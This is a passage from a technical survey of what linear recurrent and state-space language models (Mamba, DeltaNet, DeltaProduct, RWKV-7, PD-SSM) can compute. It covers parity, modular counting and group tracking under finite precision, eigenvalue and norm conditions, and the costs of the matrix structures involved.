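Only the last sequence ever changes direction. When a ≥ 0, the update never reverses the order of two states. If h₁ ≥ h₀, applying the update to both sides gives h₂ ≥ h₁, then h₃ ≥ h₂, and so on. The state can keep rising or keep falling, but it can't alternate. A fixed-width number format has finitely many values, so the state must eventually stop changing. In bfloat16, for example, the second sequence stops at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. From then on, the state is the same after an odd or even number of ones, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

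*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) gives this proof for floating-point numbers. The proof holds even though the computer rounds after every operation, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) had already proved, in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, that no network with non-negative diagonal transitions, Mamba included, can recognize parity at all lengths. Their assumption about precision is more generous, since it fixes the number of bits after the binary point but lets the whole-number part grow without limit. Under this assumption the second sequence above never stops, and the state does contain the count. The obstacle is the normalization after the recurrence, which rescales the layer's output vector to a standard length. If one coordinate holds the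 count t and another holds a constant 1, normalization turns (t, 1) into about (1, 1/t), up to a common factor. After 1,000 ones the second entry is 0.001000, and after 1,001 it is 0.000999. The outputs converge, so at finite precision they eventually become constant.

The next layer then receives a constant input, so the same reasoning applies to it and to every layer above. Sarrof and colleagues show that such a network can still use its count to check whether brackets balance, because this only requires comparing the count with zero. Parity requires the remainder after dividing the count by two, which keeps changing however large the count becomes.

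The same argument excludes every regular language that isn't aperiodic, not only parity. For any such language, there are strings u, v and w such that adding more copies of v between u and w keeps changing whether the result belongs to the language. The updates to each coordinate over one copy of v combine into a single update, whose multiplier is a product of non-negative numbers and therefore non-negative. So the state converges or grows steadily from one copy to the next, just as it does on a string of ones. Since these networks can recognize all the aperiodic languages, Sarrof and colleagues conclude that the regular languages the networks can recognize at finite precision are exactly the aperiodic ones. The language (11)* is not aperiodic, but (01)*, which contains strings such as 010101, is aperiodic despite its repetitive look, because checking it only requires comparing each symbol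 with the previous one.

A negative multiplier doesn't help with parity if it is the same for every token, as in S4. A network with a fixed multiplier of −1 can recognize (11)*, but when the input also contains zeros, the multiplier flips the state on those too. Sarrof and colleagues prove that networks with fixed transitions fail at parity even if the multipliers are complex, as long as their angles are rational numbers of degrees. They choose a number W so that every multiplier becomes non-negative when raised to the power W. If the angles are 120 and 180 degrees, for example, W = 6 works. They then consider inputs made of blocks with a one and W − 1 zeros, such as 100000 100000 100000. Each block flips the parity but multiplies every coordinate by a non-negative number, so the states at the ends of the blocks again converge or grow steadily. Parity therefore requires both a transition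 that depends on the input and an eigenvalue that is negative or not real.

### Matrices that are not diagonal

DeltaNet's transitions are not diagonal, so these proofs don't cover them. The order argument can't be applied coordinate by coordinate either. If k points midway between two axes and β = 1, DeltaNet's matrix is

```
I − kkᵀ = |  0.5  −0.5 |
          | −0.5   0.5 |
```

Its eigenvalues are 0 and 1, but because of the negative entries, raising one coordinate lowers the other.

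Grazzi and colleagues analyse the powers of such matrices. On a string of k ones, the first layer applies the same matrix A(1) k times, so the state depends on A(1)ᵏ. If the matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, every entry of this power is a sum of terms of the form cλᵏ, with one λ for each eigenvalue. Otherwise there are also terms such as kλᵏ⁻¹, which the Jordan form of the matrix (the nearest thing to a diagonal form that every matrix has) makes explicit. These terms can rise before they fall. With λ = 0.9, kλᵏ⁻¹ rises to about 3.9 at k = 9, then falls to 0.003 at k = 100. But if no eigenvalue is negative or complex, the fastest-growing term in each entry eventually outweighs the rest. The entry then moves steadily towards zero, towards some other constant, or past the largest number the format can represent, so after rounding it eventually stops changing.

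The sum of the additive terms also settles or overflows, and an induction over layers completes the proof. So a finite-precision linear RNN can solve parity at all lengths only if, in some layer and for some input, the transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. This excludes DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet with β between 0 and 1. It also excludes DeltaProduct with two updates per token and β up to 1, because the product of two symmetric matrices with non-negative eigenvalues has only non-negative eigenvalues.

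The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the fading counter with a multiplier of −0.9 satisfies it too.

### Real eigenvalues and counting modulo 3

Negative real eigenvalues only add alternation. If λ is negative, λᵏ equals |λ|ᵏ for even k and −|λ|ᵏ for odd k. The even steps therefore behave as if no eigenvalue were negative and settle on one value. The odd steps also settle on one value, which may be different. On a long string of ones, a single layer with real eigenvalues thus ends up either constant or alternating between two states. It can't count modulo 3, because that requires an output that repeats every three steps.

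Adding layers allows longer periods, but still no multiples of 3, if the products of the transition matrices also have only real eigenvalues. Suppose that the first layer's outputs alternate between two vectors p and q. Every two steps, the second layer then multiplies its state by A(p)A(q). Because this product has only real eigenvalues, the states at every second step alternate between at most two values, so the whole sequence repeats after at most four steps. A third layer can reach a period of eight, and L layers can reach 2ᴸ, with all possible periods being powers of two.

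Powers of two are an exception, because stacked parity counters can form a binary counter. The first layer holds the last binary digit of the count and flips at every 1 in the input. The second holds the next digit and flips whenever the first layer goes from 1 to 0. Two layers can therefore count modulo 4.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that, for any m that isn't a power of two, a finite-precision network can count modulo m only if some layer i has a product of 2ⁱ⁻¹ transition matrices with an eigenvalue that isn't real. Products of real diagonal matrices stay real and diagonal, and the same holds for triangular matrices, so the eigenvalues of these products are their real diagonal entries. Mamba therefore can't count modulo 3 at any depth, even with its range widened to [−1,1]. DeltaNet with β up to 2 has symmetric transition matrices, whose eigenvalues are real, so a single layer isn't enough.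 But the product of two different reflections is a rotation, which can have non-real eigenvalues, so the theorem allows two layers, and Grazzi and colleagues give a two-layer construction that works.

### Complex diagonal transitions and order

A complex multiplier can rotate a coordinate by any angle, so a diagonal network with complex entries can count modulo 3, 5 or 60 in one layer. But it lacks a good way to keep track of the order of its inputs. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, at finite precision, one layer of a diagonal network with input-dependent complex entries can track a group only if the group is commutative.

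Diagonal matrices commute, so without an additive term the state would not depend on the order of the inputs, and the result would be obvious. With an additive term, even a state consisting of a single number can depend on order. For example, applying h → −h and then h → 1 − h turns h into h + 1, while the reverse order gives h − 1. The proof has to show that this dependence on order does not help the network track a group indefinitely.

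Its first step is a lemma about coordinates that shrink. Suppose the swap of x and y multiplies some coordinate by −0.9, and we insert 1,000 extra copies of that swap after every input. The correct answers stay the same, because an even number of identical swaps changes nothing. But whatever the coordinate held is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the coordinate always ends up at the fixed point of that swap. A network that is right on every sequence must also be right on these padded ones, in which the coordinate carries no information. Since an input followed by 1,000 swaps amounts to one diagonal update with one additive term, the padding can be built into a second network, which tracks the same group with the coordinate frozen at a constant.

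The lemma also covers coordinates that an input stretches or causes to drift. Enough copies of that input push such a coordinate out of the number format's range, and it again ends up at a constant, which represents infinity. So the only coordinates that matter are those that every input either leaves unchanged or rotates at a fixed distance from a center.

Contraction therefore conflicts with state tracking. If a single input shrinks a coordinate by even a thousandth, that coordinate is useless for tracking a group over unlimited lengths. This does not automatically rule out gates computed with a sigmoid. Although a sigmoid is mathematically always below 1, Grazzi and colleagues point out that its value can round to exactly 1 in finite precision. The lemma applies only to reversible changes, because a reset needs contraction.

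The remaining coordinates all rotate, but possibly around different centers. For example, the two updates above, h → −h and h → 1 − h, turn the number line around 0 and ½. Suppose they represent the swap of x and y and the swap of y and z in S₃, respectively. Doing the first swap and then the second, three times over, restores the original arrangement but moves the state from h to h + 3. A decoder could correct for this by taking the remainder after division by 3, and with another coordinate that records whether the number of swaps is odd, it could identify all six arrangements. But the state can grow by 1 every two steps, so it eventually leaves the range of any fixed format. The same happens with any two centers, because rotating around one and then back around the other shifts the state by a fixed amount, and repeating this makes the state diverge. All inputs must therefore rotate a coordinate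 around the same center. Rotations around one center commute, so the group must be commutative.

### What extra diagonal layers add

A second layer can get around this limit because its multipliers may depend on the first layer's state. For S₃, the two layers can hold the two counters described earlier. The first layer's state flips between 1 (even) and −1 (odd) at every swap. The second layer stores the counter modulo 3 as an angle, with 120 degrees for each unit, so a swap of y and z turns it by 120 degrees, forwards or backwards depending on the first layer. On the earlier example, the two layers do the following:

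| Command | Layer 1 before | Rotation in layer 2 | Layer 1 after | Angle in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 | 0° |
| swap x, y | 1 | 0° | −1 | 0° |
| swap y, z | −1 | −120° | 1 | 240° |
| swap x, y | 1 | 0° | −1 | 240° |

The final angle of 240 degrees and the −1 match the earlier readings of 2 and "odd". If the first two commands were swapped, the angle after them would be 120 degrees instead of 240. Each layer rotates around a single center and never shrinks anything.

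Shakerinava and colleagues prove that k layers can track a group G exactly when G has a subnormal series of length k with commutative factors. Such a series is a chain of k steps from G down to the one-element group, in which each group is a normal subgroup of the one before it and each quotient is commutative. A subgroup N of G is normal if a·n·a⁻¹ belongs to N for every n in N and every a in G. The quotient G/N is G with elements that differ only by a member of N treated as the same. For S₃, the chain goes through the subgroup of three cyclic rearrangements, and the first quotient is the even–odd counter.

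The proof removes one layer at a time. The first layer reaches the same state after a and b as after b and a, so it can track at most a commutative quotient of G. The products of the input sequences that return this layer to a given state form a normal subgroup. The first layer can't distinguish between these sequences, so the other k − 1 layers have to track the subgroup. Repeating the argument gives the chain.

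The group therefore determines the minimum depth. S₃ and A₄ need two layers, and S₄ needs three. A₅ isn't commutative and can't be broken down, so it has no such chain. No number of complex diagonal layers can track A₅, or S₅, which contains it, at finite precision.

### The circuit argument for S₅

Merrill and colleagues reach the limit on S₅ with a different argument, which lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. They compare two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using AND, OR and threshold gates with any number of inputs. A threshold gate checks whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve using only gates with few inputs, if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

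In a diagonal network, each input's contribution to each coordinate of the state is a long product of ordinary numbers. TC⁰ circuits can multiply and add long lists of numbers at a fixed depth, so they can also compute any fixed number of layers at a fixed depth. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) explains that the word problem of every non-solvable group, including S₅, is complete for NC¹, meaning that it is in NC¹ and very simple circuits can translate any other problem in the class into it. If a diagonal network with a fixed number of layers could solve the word problem of S₅ at every length, all of NC¹ would lie inside TC⁰. Such a network therefore can't solve it if the two classes differ, as is widely conjectured.

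The argument also covers non-diagonal transition matrices that stay the same at every step, and some that change with the input. Merrill and colleagues consider a version of Mamba in which a fixed, diagonalizable matrix A replaces the diagonal one, and the transition is exp(δA), where δ depends on the input. All these transitions have the same eigenvectors, so a single change of coordinates makes them all diagonal. A full matrix therefore adds no expressive power here unless its eigenvectors change with the input. But when the eigenvectors change, limits on the eigenvalues are no longer enough for stability, so the networks this proof doesn't cover need a stronger condition, such as a limit on the norm.

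Threshold gates can count, so parity and the word problems of all solvable groups are in TC⁰, and the circuit argument can't rule them out. Shakerinava and colleagues note that knowing a network is in TC⁰ isn't enough to determine which TC⁰ problems it can solve. They prove, without relying on any conjecture, that complex diagonal networks can't solve the word problem of S₅, but the proof assumes a fixed number of bits.

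### Dependence on arithmetic and length

These proofs make different assumptions about how the network stores numbers and what it may do with its state afterwards:

| Proof | Transitions | Numbers | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarrof and colleagues | non-negative diagonal | unlimited whole part, fixed number of fractional bits | linear maps, gates and normalization |
| Grazzi and colleagues | any matrices that fail the eigenvalue condition | a fixed, finite set | any function |
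| Shakerinava and colleagues | complex diagonal | fixed precision, with overflow giving a constant | any function |
| Merrill and colleagues | fixed, or with shared eigenvectors | bits grow with the logarithm of the length | standard network layers |

Entries from different rows can't be combined freely. With the first row's unlimited whole numbers and the second row's unrestricted decoder, a network could solve parity by counting the ones and having the decoder take the remainder after dividing by two.

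Nowak and colleagues show that what a network can compute can depend on its arithmetic. Unsigned 8-bit integers usually wrap around, so 255 is followed by 0. In this format 128 + 128 = 0, so a network that adds 128 for each 1 in the input tracks parity with a multiplier of 1. The proof by order fails here because adding 1 to the largest number gives the smallest.

Another common kind of integer arithmetic clamps results to a range, for example from −127 to 127. With clamping, subtracting 127 from −5 and then adding it back gives 0, because the intermediate result of −132 is clamped to −127. The same two steps leave 5 unchanged. They therefore compute the nonlinear function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and keeps positive ones. Nowak and colleagues prove that a recurrence with linear equations can simulate any finite automaton in this way. They also object that the relevant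 theorem of Merrill and colleagues evaluates the whole input at once and doesn't finish each step before the next begins. Grazzi and colleagues make a similar simplification by computing products of matrices exactly and rounding only afterwards. These objections show that the theorems are about idealized networks. But a network that relied on clamping to get around the theorems' limits would no longer have affine steps, so a parallel scan could give the wrong result.

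A more important limitation in practice is that all these results concern sequences of unlimited length. The number of ones can be stored exactly up to 256 in bfloat16 and up to more than 16 million in 32-bit floating point. Within these limits, a network with non-negative eigenvalues could solve parity by counting the ones, if its decoder learned to take the remainder after dividing by two. Slow contraction also causes errors only on long inputs. With a multiplier of −0.999, the gap between the states for "odd" and "even" takes about 5,500 ones to shrink to 0.4% of its original size. For S₅, the circuit argument assumes a fixed number of layers, so it doesn't apply to a network that gets deeper as its inputs get longer.

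Shakerinava and colleagues remark that many applications only require tracking over moderately long sequences. The proofs also do not predict how often a network will fail on ordinary inputs. The parity proof for non-negative eigenvalues uses long runs of ones, which are rare in random strings, and a network that fails on those may fail less often on other strings.

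## Which transitions are enough, and what norm they need

The results so far show which transitions are too weak to track a state. Showing that a design is strong enough requires constructing explicit matrices that carry out the state changes. Reversible changes never need matrices with a norm above 1, and one layer can track any finite group. Changes that merge two states into one are harder and often need either more layers or transitions with a norm above 1.

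### Swaps, rotations and permutations

DeltaNet's matrix I − βkkᵀ swaps two coordinates if β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2:

```
I − 2kkᵀ = | 1  0 | − |  1  −1 | = | 0  1 |
           | 0  1 |   | −1   1 |   | 1  0 |
```

With β = 1, the same k would replace both coordinates with their average and lose the difference between them.

Applying two different reflections in a row gives a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors. For example, swapping items 1 and 2, then items 2 and 3, cycles the three items. If the state is a list of three numbers, this cycle rotates it by 120 degrees around the direction (1, 1, 1). Products of up to n − 1 swaps give every permutation of n items.

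Grazzi and colleagues show that, with β between 0 and 2, such products can form any n × n matrix with norm at most 1, and no others, using at most 3n factors. The proof writes the matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries σᵢ between 0 and 1. U and Vᵀ each take at most n reflections, by the Cartan–Dieudonné theorem. S takes another n factors, each of which shrinks one coordinate, with β = 1 − σᵢ. So a designer who already limits the norm to 1 can use these products without ruling out any more matrices, though the extra factors require more computation.

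But β has to reach exactly 2. Grazzi and colleagues also prove that if every β stays below 2, each eigenvalue of the product is either exactly 1 or smaller than 1 in absolute value. The product can then still rotate parts of the state, but it also shrinks them. Siems and colleagues show that the product of two factors can have complex eigenvalues only if both β₁ and β₂ exceed 1. Their absolute value is √((β₁ − 1)(β₂ − 1)), so with β₁ = β₂ = 1.9, each application of the product shrinks the rotating part of the state by a tenth.

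### One layer for any finite group

Every finite group is a group of permutations of some n items, so the permutation matrices that tracked S₃ earlier work for any finite group, with the list (1, 2, …, n) as the starting state. Grazzi and colleagues prove that one layer can do this with k − 1 reflections per token if no input moves more than k items. For S₅, the state needs only five numbers, whose order identifies each of the 120 arrangements. The decoder has to turn that order into an answer, which may be hard to learn. But the recurrence uses only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it works in finite precision at any sequence length.

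If every input swaps two items or does nothing, a single DeltaNet layer with β up to 2 is enough, even though the swaps together can produce all of S₅. Counting modulo m takes two reflections per token and a state of two numbers. Text may also spread one change over several tokens, as in "3+2+4", where each addition takes two. If a change takes four tokens, one reflection per token gives four reflections, enough for any permutation of five items.

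Some groups need fewer reflections than the count of swaps suggests. Each of a cube's 24 rotations permutes its four long diagonals in a different way, so S₄ is the same group as the rotations of a cube. Similarly, A₅ is the group of rotations of a dodecahedron. Any rotation of three-dimensional space is a product of two reflections, so Siems and colleagues conclude that one layer with two reflections per token and keys of three numbers can track either group. The general theorem allows for three reflections for S₄ and four for A₅. No diagonal network can track A₅ at any depth.

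### Using layers in place of reflections

A DeltaProduct layer's computation grows in proportion to the number of reflections per token, so it is useful to know whether extra layers can replace extra reflections. They can for addition modulo m, as Grazzi and colleagues show with a two-layer DeltaNet whose first layer records whether the number of tokens so far is odd or even.

In a simple version of it for m = 3, the second layer stores a total of c as an angle of 120c degrees after an even number of tokens and −120c degrees after an odd number. To add x, it reverses the sign of the angle and then shifts it by 120x degrees, backwards or forwards depending on the first layer. Together, these two steps are a single reflection. The decoder gets the sign of the stored angle from the first layer.

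Siems and colleagues prove that DeltaProduct can solve the word problem of the permutation group Sₙ in one layer with n − 1 reflections per token, in three layers with at least two, or in four layers with one. The three- and four-layer versions divide the input into blocks of m tokens, where m is n − 1 divided by the number of reflections per token, rounded up. The earlier layers compute the combined permutation of each block and split it into m pieces, each of which the last layer can apply in one step. The last layer applies these pieces during the next block, so it lags behind the input. Its decoder corrects for this delay by applying the remaining pieces and the permutations of the current block.

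To choose the right piece, the network has to know the last 2m tokens and the position within a cycle of 2m. In the proof, the feed-forward network before the last layer looks the answer up in a table with 2m(n!)²ᵐ entries. For S₅ this gives:

| Reflections per token | Layers | m | Entries in the look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | not needed | none |
| 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 | 830 million |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 340 quadrillion |

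We can therefore conclude little about networks of realistic width from the four-layer result, although the table for S₃ has only 5,184 entries. A trained network might compute the same function more compactly, but the theorem doesn't show how.

These constructions also let the decoder compute any function of the state. In the actual architecture, each head reads out its state and normalizes the result before passing it to the feed-forward network. Siems and colleagues note that if the readout is a single large number, normalization removes almost everything except its sign. They show that a suitable readout vector and a large enough constant in the normalization can preserve the distinctions between states.

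### Why merging states is harder

All the constructions above use reversible changes. A reset, which sends every state to the same one, is irreversible but easy, because it can multiply the old state by zero, which has norm zero. Changes that merge some states but keep others distinct are harder.

For example, a document can be a draft (state 1), approved (state 2) or archived (state 3). The command "withdraw" turns a draft or an approved document into a draft, so it merges states 1 and 2 into state 1. The command "approve" turns either into an approved document, so it merges them into state 2. Neither command affects an archived document.

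Suppose that one layer represents each state by a single vector, p₁, p₂ or p₃, and that its transitions have a norm of at most 1. Each update is then an affine map f that never increases the distance between two points. A short geometric argument shows that no such layer can carry out both commands:

1. "Withdraw" sends both p₁ and p₂ to p₁. An affine map that sends two points to the same place does the same to the whole line through them, so every point q on that line goes to p₁.
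2. The same map leaves p₃ where it is. Since f can't increase distances, the distance from p₃ to q is at least the distance from f(p₃) = p₃ to f(q) = p₁.
3. So p₁ is the closest point to p₃ on the line, and the triangle p₁p₂p₃ has a right angle at p₁.
4. For "approve", the same reasoning puts a right angle at p₂. No triangle has two right angles.

The three points can't lie on one line either, because the point on that line closest to p₃ would be p₃ itself. Each command is possible on its own. For example, if p₁ = (0, 0), p₂ = (1, 0) and p₃ = (0, 1), "withdraw" sets the first coordinate to zero.

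The assumption of one vector per state is essential. Without it, one coordinate can record whether the document is archived, and another can record whether the last command was "approve" or "withdraw". Both commands then keep the first coordinate and overwrite the second, with A = diag(1, 0), whose norm is 1. The decoder ignores the second coordinate if the document is archived, so state 3 has two vectors, one for each possible last command.

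With unlimited precision, dropping the assumption would make the question trivial. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* gives an example in which the state is a single number and the transition is 1. At step t, the network multiplies the input, coded as a rational number, by the square root of the t-th prime and adds the result to the state. Different input sequences of the same length always give different totals, so a look-up table could answer any question about the sequence, but the table would grow exponentially with the sequence length.

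### How extra layers do the merging

A network with more layers can handle merges without any norm above 1 by using Krohn and Rhodes's decomposition, which turns an automaton into a cascade of stages. Each stage receives the input and the states of the earlier stages. In the version Grazzi and colleagues use, every input to a stage either permutes that stage's states or resets them all to one state.

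At first it seems odd that permutations and resets could produce a partial merge. The trick is to keep track of where the system is *not*. Take three states, an input r that moves them around in a cycle (1 → 2 → 3 → 1), and an input m that moves 2 to 1 and leaves 1 and 3 alone. The first stage stores one state that it can rule out. When r arrives, the excluded state moves around the cycle with the others, which is a permutation. When m arrives, the system can't be in state 2 afterwards, so the first stage resets its excluded state to 2. The second stage only has to say which of the two remaining candidates is correct. For the input m, it does the following:

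| Excluded before m | Candidates before m | Where m sends them | Change in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | the candidates stay distinct |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | none |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | both to 1 | reset |

The second stage has two states, and every input either keeps them distinct or maps both to the same state. So each stage needs only permutation matrices, which have a norm of 1, and the zero matrix. The second stage depends on which state was excluded before the current token. A network can supply this information through a short convolution, which gives a layer access to the last few tokens.

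Grazzi and colleagues use the decomposition to prove that linear RNNs with products of Householder matrices can recognize every regular language. Their construction uses up to 2ⁿ layers for an automaton with n states, but they conjecture that the number could be at most proportional to n. The excluded-state method supports this conjecture because each stage removes one candidate state, so n states take n − 1 stages.

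Resetting the state with Householder products alone takes n projections, because their product must be the zero matrix, whereas a gate can multiply the whole state by zero. Siems and colleagues use such a gate to prove that Gated DeltaProduct can recognize every regular language, even with one Householder factor per token. Their construction uses up to four layers for each stage of the cascade, with look-up tables like the ones above. A norm limit of 1 therefore doesn't exclude any regular language if the network can be as deep and wide as needed. The number of layers in these constructions depends on the language, but four are always enough for group word problems.

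### RWKV-7's copy matrices

RWKV-7 avoids this growth in depth by allowing transitions with a norm above 1. Its matrix is diag(w) − ck(a ⊙ k)ᵀ, where the theory uses c = 2 and trained models use c = 1. Suppose that c = 2, w = (1, 1) and k = (1, −1)/√2. Then the vector a decides between a swap and a merge:

```
a = (1, 1):  | 0  1 |      a = (1, 0):  | 0  0 |
             | 1  0 |                   | 1  1 |
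```

With a = (1, 0), the matrix sends a state in either position to the second. Siems and colleagues call this a copy matrix, because it copies one column of the identity matrix onto another. Its norm is √2, since it maps the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to (0, √2).

Peng and colleagues proved that any transition of an automaton with n states is a product of n matrices, each a swap, a copy or the identity. They used the same block-by-block delay to show that four layers of RWKV-7 can recognize any regular language. The look-up table in their proof has 2n·s²ⁿ entries for s input symbols, which is about 21 million for ten states and two symbols. Siems and colleagues add that a single layer could recognize the automaton's language if it multiplied n RWKV-7 matrices together at each token.

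The larger norm removes the guarantee of stability. Siems and colleagues prove this with two matrices that RWKV-7 can produce even at c = 1, with both decay rates in w at their upper limit of 1:

```
A = | 1  −0.433 |      A′ = |  0.75   0 |
    | 0   0.75  |           | −0.433  1 |
```

Both matrices have the eigenvalues 1 and 0.75, so applying either one alone never makes a state grow indefinitely. But their product has an eigenvalue of about 1.23, so a network that alternates between them for 100 tokens can enlarge its state more than 30,000-fold. The two matrices use different vectors a, which is unavoidable in a network that has both swaps and copies.

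The proof shows that an unstable sequence exists, but it doesn't show that any text produces one, and decay rates below 1 would reduce the growth. The construction for regular languages is stable by itself, because it uses only swaps, copies and identity matrices, whose products never become large. However, nothing in RWKV-7 confines training to such matrices.

Siems and colleagues also state that, in general, products stay bounded exactly when their spectral radius never exceeds 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Every power of [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has a spectral radius of 1, yet the upper right entry grows by 1 at every step.

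### A different norm

The triangle proof depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, merging causes no conflict. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are then all at distance 2 from each other, and moving either of the first two onto the other leaves its distance to the third unchanged.

This observation extends to any automaton. Each of the N states gets its own coordinate, and each input gets a matrix with a single 1 in every column, in the row of the next state. One layer with such matrices tracks the automaton exactly. A matrix of this form can have a Euclidean norm as high as √N, if all its 1s are in the same row. Products of these matrices have the same form, so their entries never exceed 1 and their norm never exceeds √N, however long the sequence is. Grazzi and colleagues describe this one-layer construction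 but set it aside because norms above 1 can make a recurrence unstable. Instability is a risk if a design permits all matrices of such a norm, but not if it permits only matrices of this form.

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices* introduces PD-SSM, which builds the restriction into the network. Its transition matrix is the product PD, where P has a single 1 in each column and D is diagonal with complex entries. Multiplying two such matrices gives another with one nonzero entry per column, which can be stored as N positions and N values. Merging two steps therefore takes on the order of N operations, compared with N³ for full matrices. D can also count modulo m with a single complex number, whereas P alone would need m coordinates.

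The stability bound for PD-SSM assumes that every entry of D has an absolute value of at most 1 − ε. If the starting state and every additive term have a length of at most B, the state's length stays below √N·B/ε. This is because the absolute values of the entries in a vector of length B sum to at most √N·B, and each transition multiplies this sum by at most 1 − ε. With N = 128 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,130B, compared with 100B if the transitions had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.99. Gradients can't explode either, because backpropagation through a step computes each gradient entry by multiplying one entry from the later step by a number below 1 in absolute value.

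However, the guarantee of exact tracking requires entries of exactly 1, where ε is zero and the bound becomes infinite. The two theorems therefore hold at different settings of the same network. The conflict is mild for pure tracking, because the additive term is zero and the state has only one nonzero coordinate, whose position identifies the automaton's state even as its magnitude shrinks. With a multiplier of 0.99, the magnitude takes about 8,700 steps to fall below the normal range of 32-bit floating point. But if the layer also adds other content to the same coordinates, the old state soon becomes too small to distinguish from that content.

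*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices* also proves that the size of the state is nearly the smallest possible. With one vector per automaton state, a single layer needs at least N − 1 coordinates for some automata with N states. If p₁, the vector for state 1, were an affine combination of the other vectors, such as the midpoint of two of them, any affine map that fixed the others would also fix p₁, so no input could change state 1 alone. N vectors without such a relation need at least N − 1 dimensions.

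Siems and colleagues ask whether a continuous family of matrices could be stable and still let a network recognize every regular language in a fixed number of layers. The non-negative matrices whose columns sum to 1, which Mohri used to add long numbers, appear to meet both conditions. They vary continuously, their products have a norm of at most √N, and they include every matrix with a single 1 per column. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation they require, because they are generally dense.

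### The cost of choosing the matrix

Sparse matrices take little compute to multiply, but PD-SSM uses a lot of compute to generate them. For every token, it mixes K trainable N × N matrices in proportions that depend on the input, then keeps only the largest entry of each column. With N = 1,000, it computes a million entries per token to choose a thousand positions. *Flash PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Mamba-2 model with the same number of parameters runs more than 40 times faster than PD-SSM.

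Their own version picks one of the K matrices for each token instead of mixing them. It finds the largest entry of each column only once per training step, so each token needs just a list of N positions. This reduces the memory for a sequence of length L from the order of LN² to LN. The one-layer guarantee still holds because an automaton needs only one matrix per input symbol. In language models of up to 3 billion parameters, Carzaniga and colleagues measured training speed within 6% of DeltaNet's and memory use 4 to 12% lower.

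Both versions make a discrete choice. A slight change in the weights usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses the gradient of a softmax, a smooth version of the choice, while the network itself still chooses a single entry.

### Diagonal rotations and dense blocks

Designers can also accept the limits of diagonal matrices and use everything possible within them. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (Karuvally, Keller and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUSSM, whose transition multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of absolute value 1. The input sets the angle, so one layer can count modulo any number. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two such layers can implement the S₃ counter described earlier.

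Exact rotation also simplifies the computation. To find how far an early input has rotated by step t, the network can subtract the total angle up to that input from the total angle up to t, so it needs only one running total per coordinate. With decaying multipliers, the same method would require dividing by a product that shrinks towards zero and soon becomes too small to represent in floating point.

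However, AUSSM can't erase anything, because its rotations can't reset the state. Karuvally and colleagues therefore alternate its layers with Mamba layers, whose multipliers can approach zero. They prove that the combination can recognize every regular language whose automaton contains only solvable groups, assuming that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Like every diagonal network, it still can't handle S₅ or A₅.

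At the other extreme, a full N × N matrix can represent any change among N states in one layer, but merging two steps takes on the order of N³ operations. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices* compares several designs in between. One divides the state into small blocks of size b and uses a full matrix within each, so a block of four coordinates can hold any four-state automaton. Merging two steps then takes on the order of Nb² operations. Another design uses a dense matrix at every sixteenth token and diagonal matrices at the rest. Neither structure limits the norm, so designers have to add a limit separately. The norm of a block-diagonal matrix is the largest norm among its blocks.

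In the table below, N is the number of coordinates in the state. The last column gives the approximate number of operations needed to apply one transition to a state vector, and other resource use where it matters. The third column assumes that a design can reach the ends of its parameter ranges, such as β = 2 or a multiplier of exactly 1.

| Structure | Limit on the norm | What one layer can track | Cost |
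|---|---|---|---|
| AUSSM: diagonal, absolute value 1 | exactly 1 | commutative groups | N |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 1 | permutations, if each input is one swap or no change | N |
| DeltaProduct with r factors, β up to 2 | 1 | permutations, if each input moves at most r + 1 items; with r = 2, also A₅ and S₄ | rN |
| Gated DeltaProduct with r factors | 1 | the same, plus resets | rN |
| RWKV-7 with c = 2 | √2 for a copy; no limit on long products | automata in which each input is a swap, a copy or no change | N |
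| PD-SSM | √N, also for long products | any automaton with N states | N, plus N² memory per token to choose the matrix |
| Flash PD-SSM | √N, also for long products | any automaton with N states | N, with N memory per token |
| Full matrix within blocks of size b | none unless added | any automaton with b states in each block | Nb, and Nb² to merge two steps |
| Full matrix | none unless added | any automaton with N states | N², and N³ to merge two steps |

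## Why linear trackers accumulate errors

The constructions above use exact matrices, such as a 120-degree rotation. Training usually only gets close to such values, so a trained network makes a small error at every step. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a linear RNN that tracks states exactly cannot shrink these errors. They also measured how errors develop inside trained networks. On all but the easiest of their tasks, most linear RNNs lost track of the state within a few hundred steps, while two simple nonlinear networks were still accurate after 1,000.

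### Why a linear update can't pull a state back

Suppose that a network stores each state g of a system as one vector, c(g). Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every state where it was, such as two flips of a switch or three ones in a count modulo 3. The network's updates over this sequence combine into one affine map, F(h) = Ah + b. If the tracking is exact, F returns every state's vector to itself. The proof then takes four steps:

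1. For any two states g and g′, F(c(g)) − F(c(g′)) = A(c(g) − c(g′)), because b cancels in the subtraction.
2. F returns both vectors to themselves, so the left side is just c(g) − c(g′). A therefore leaves the difference between the two vectors unchanged.
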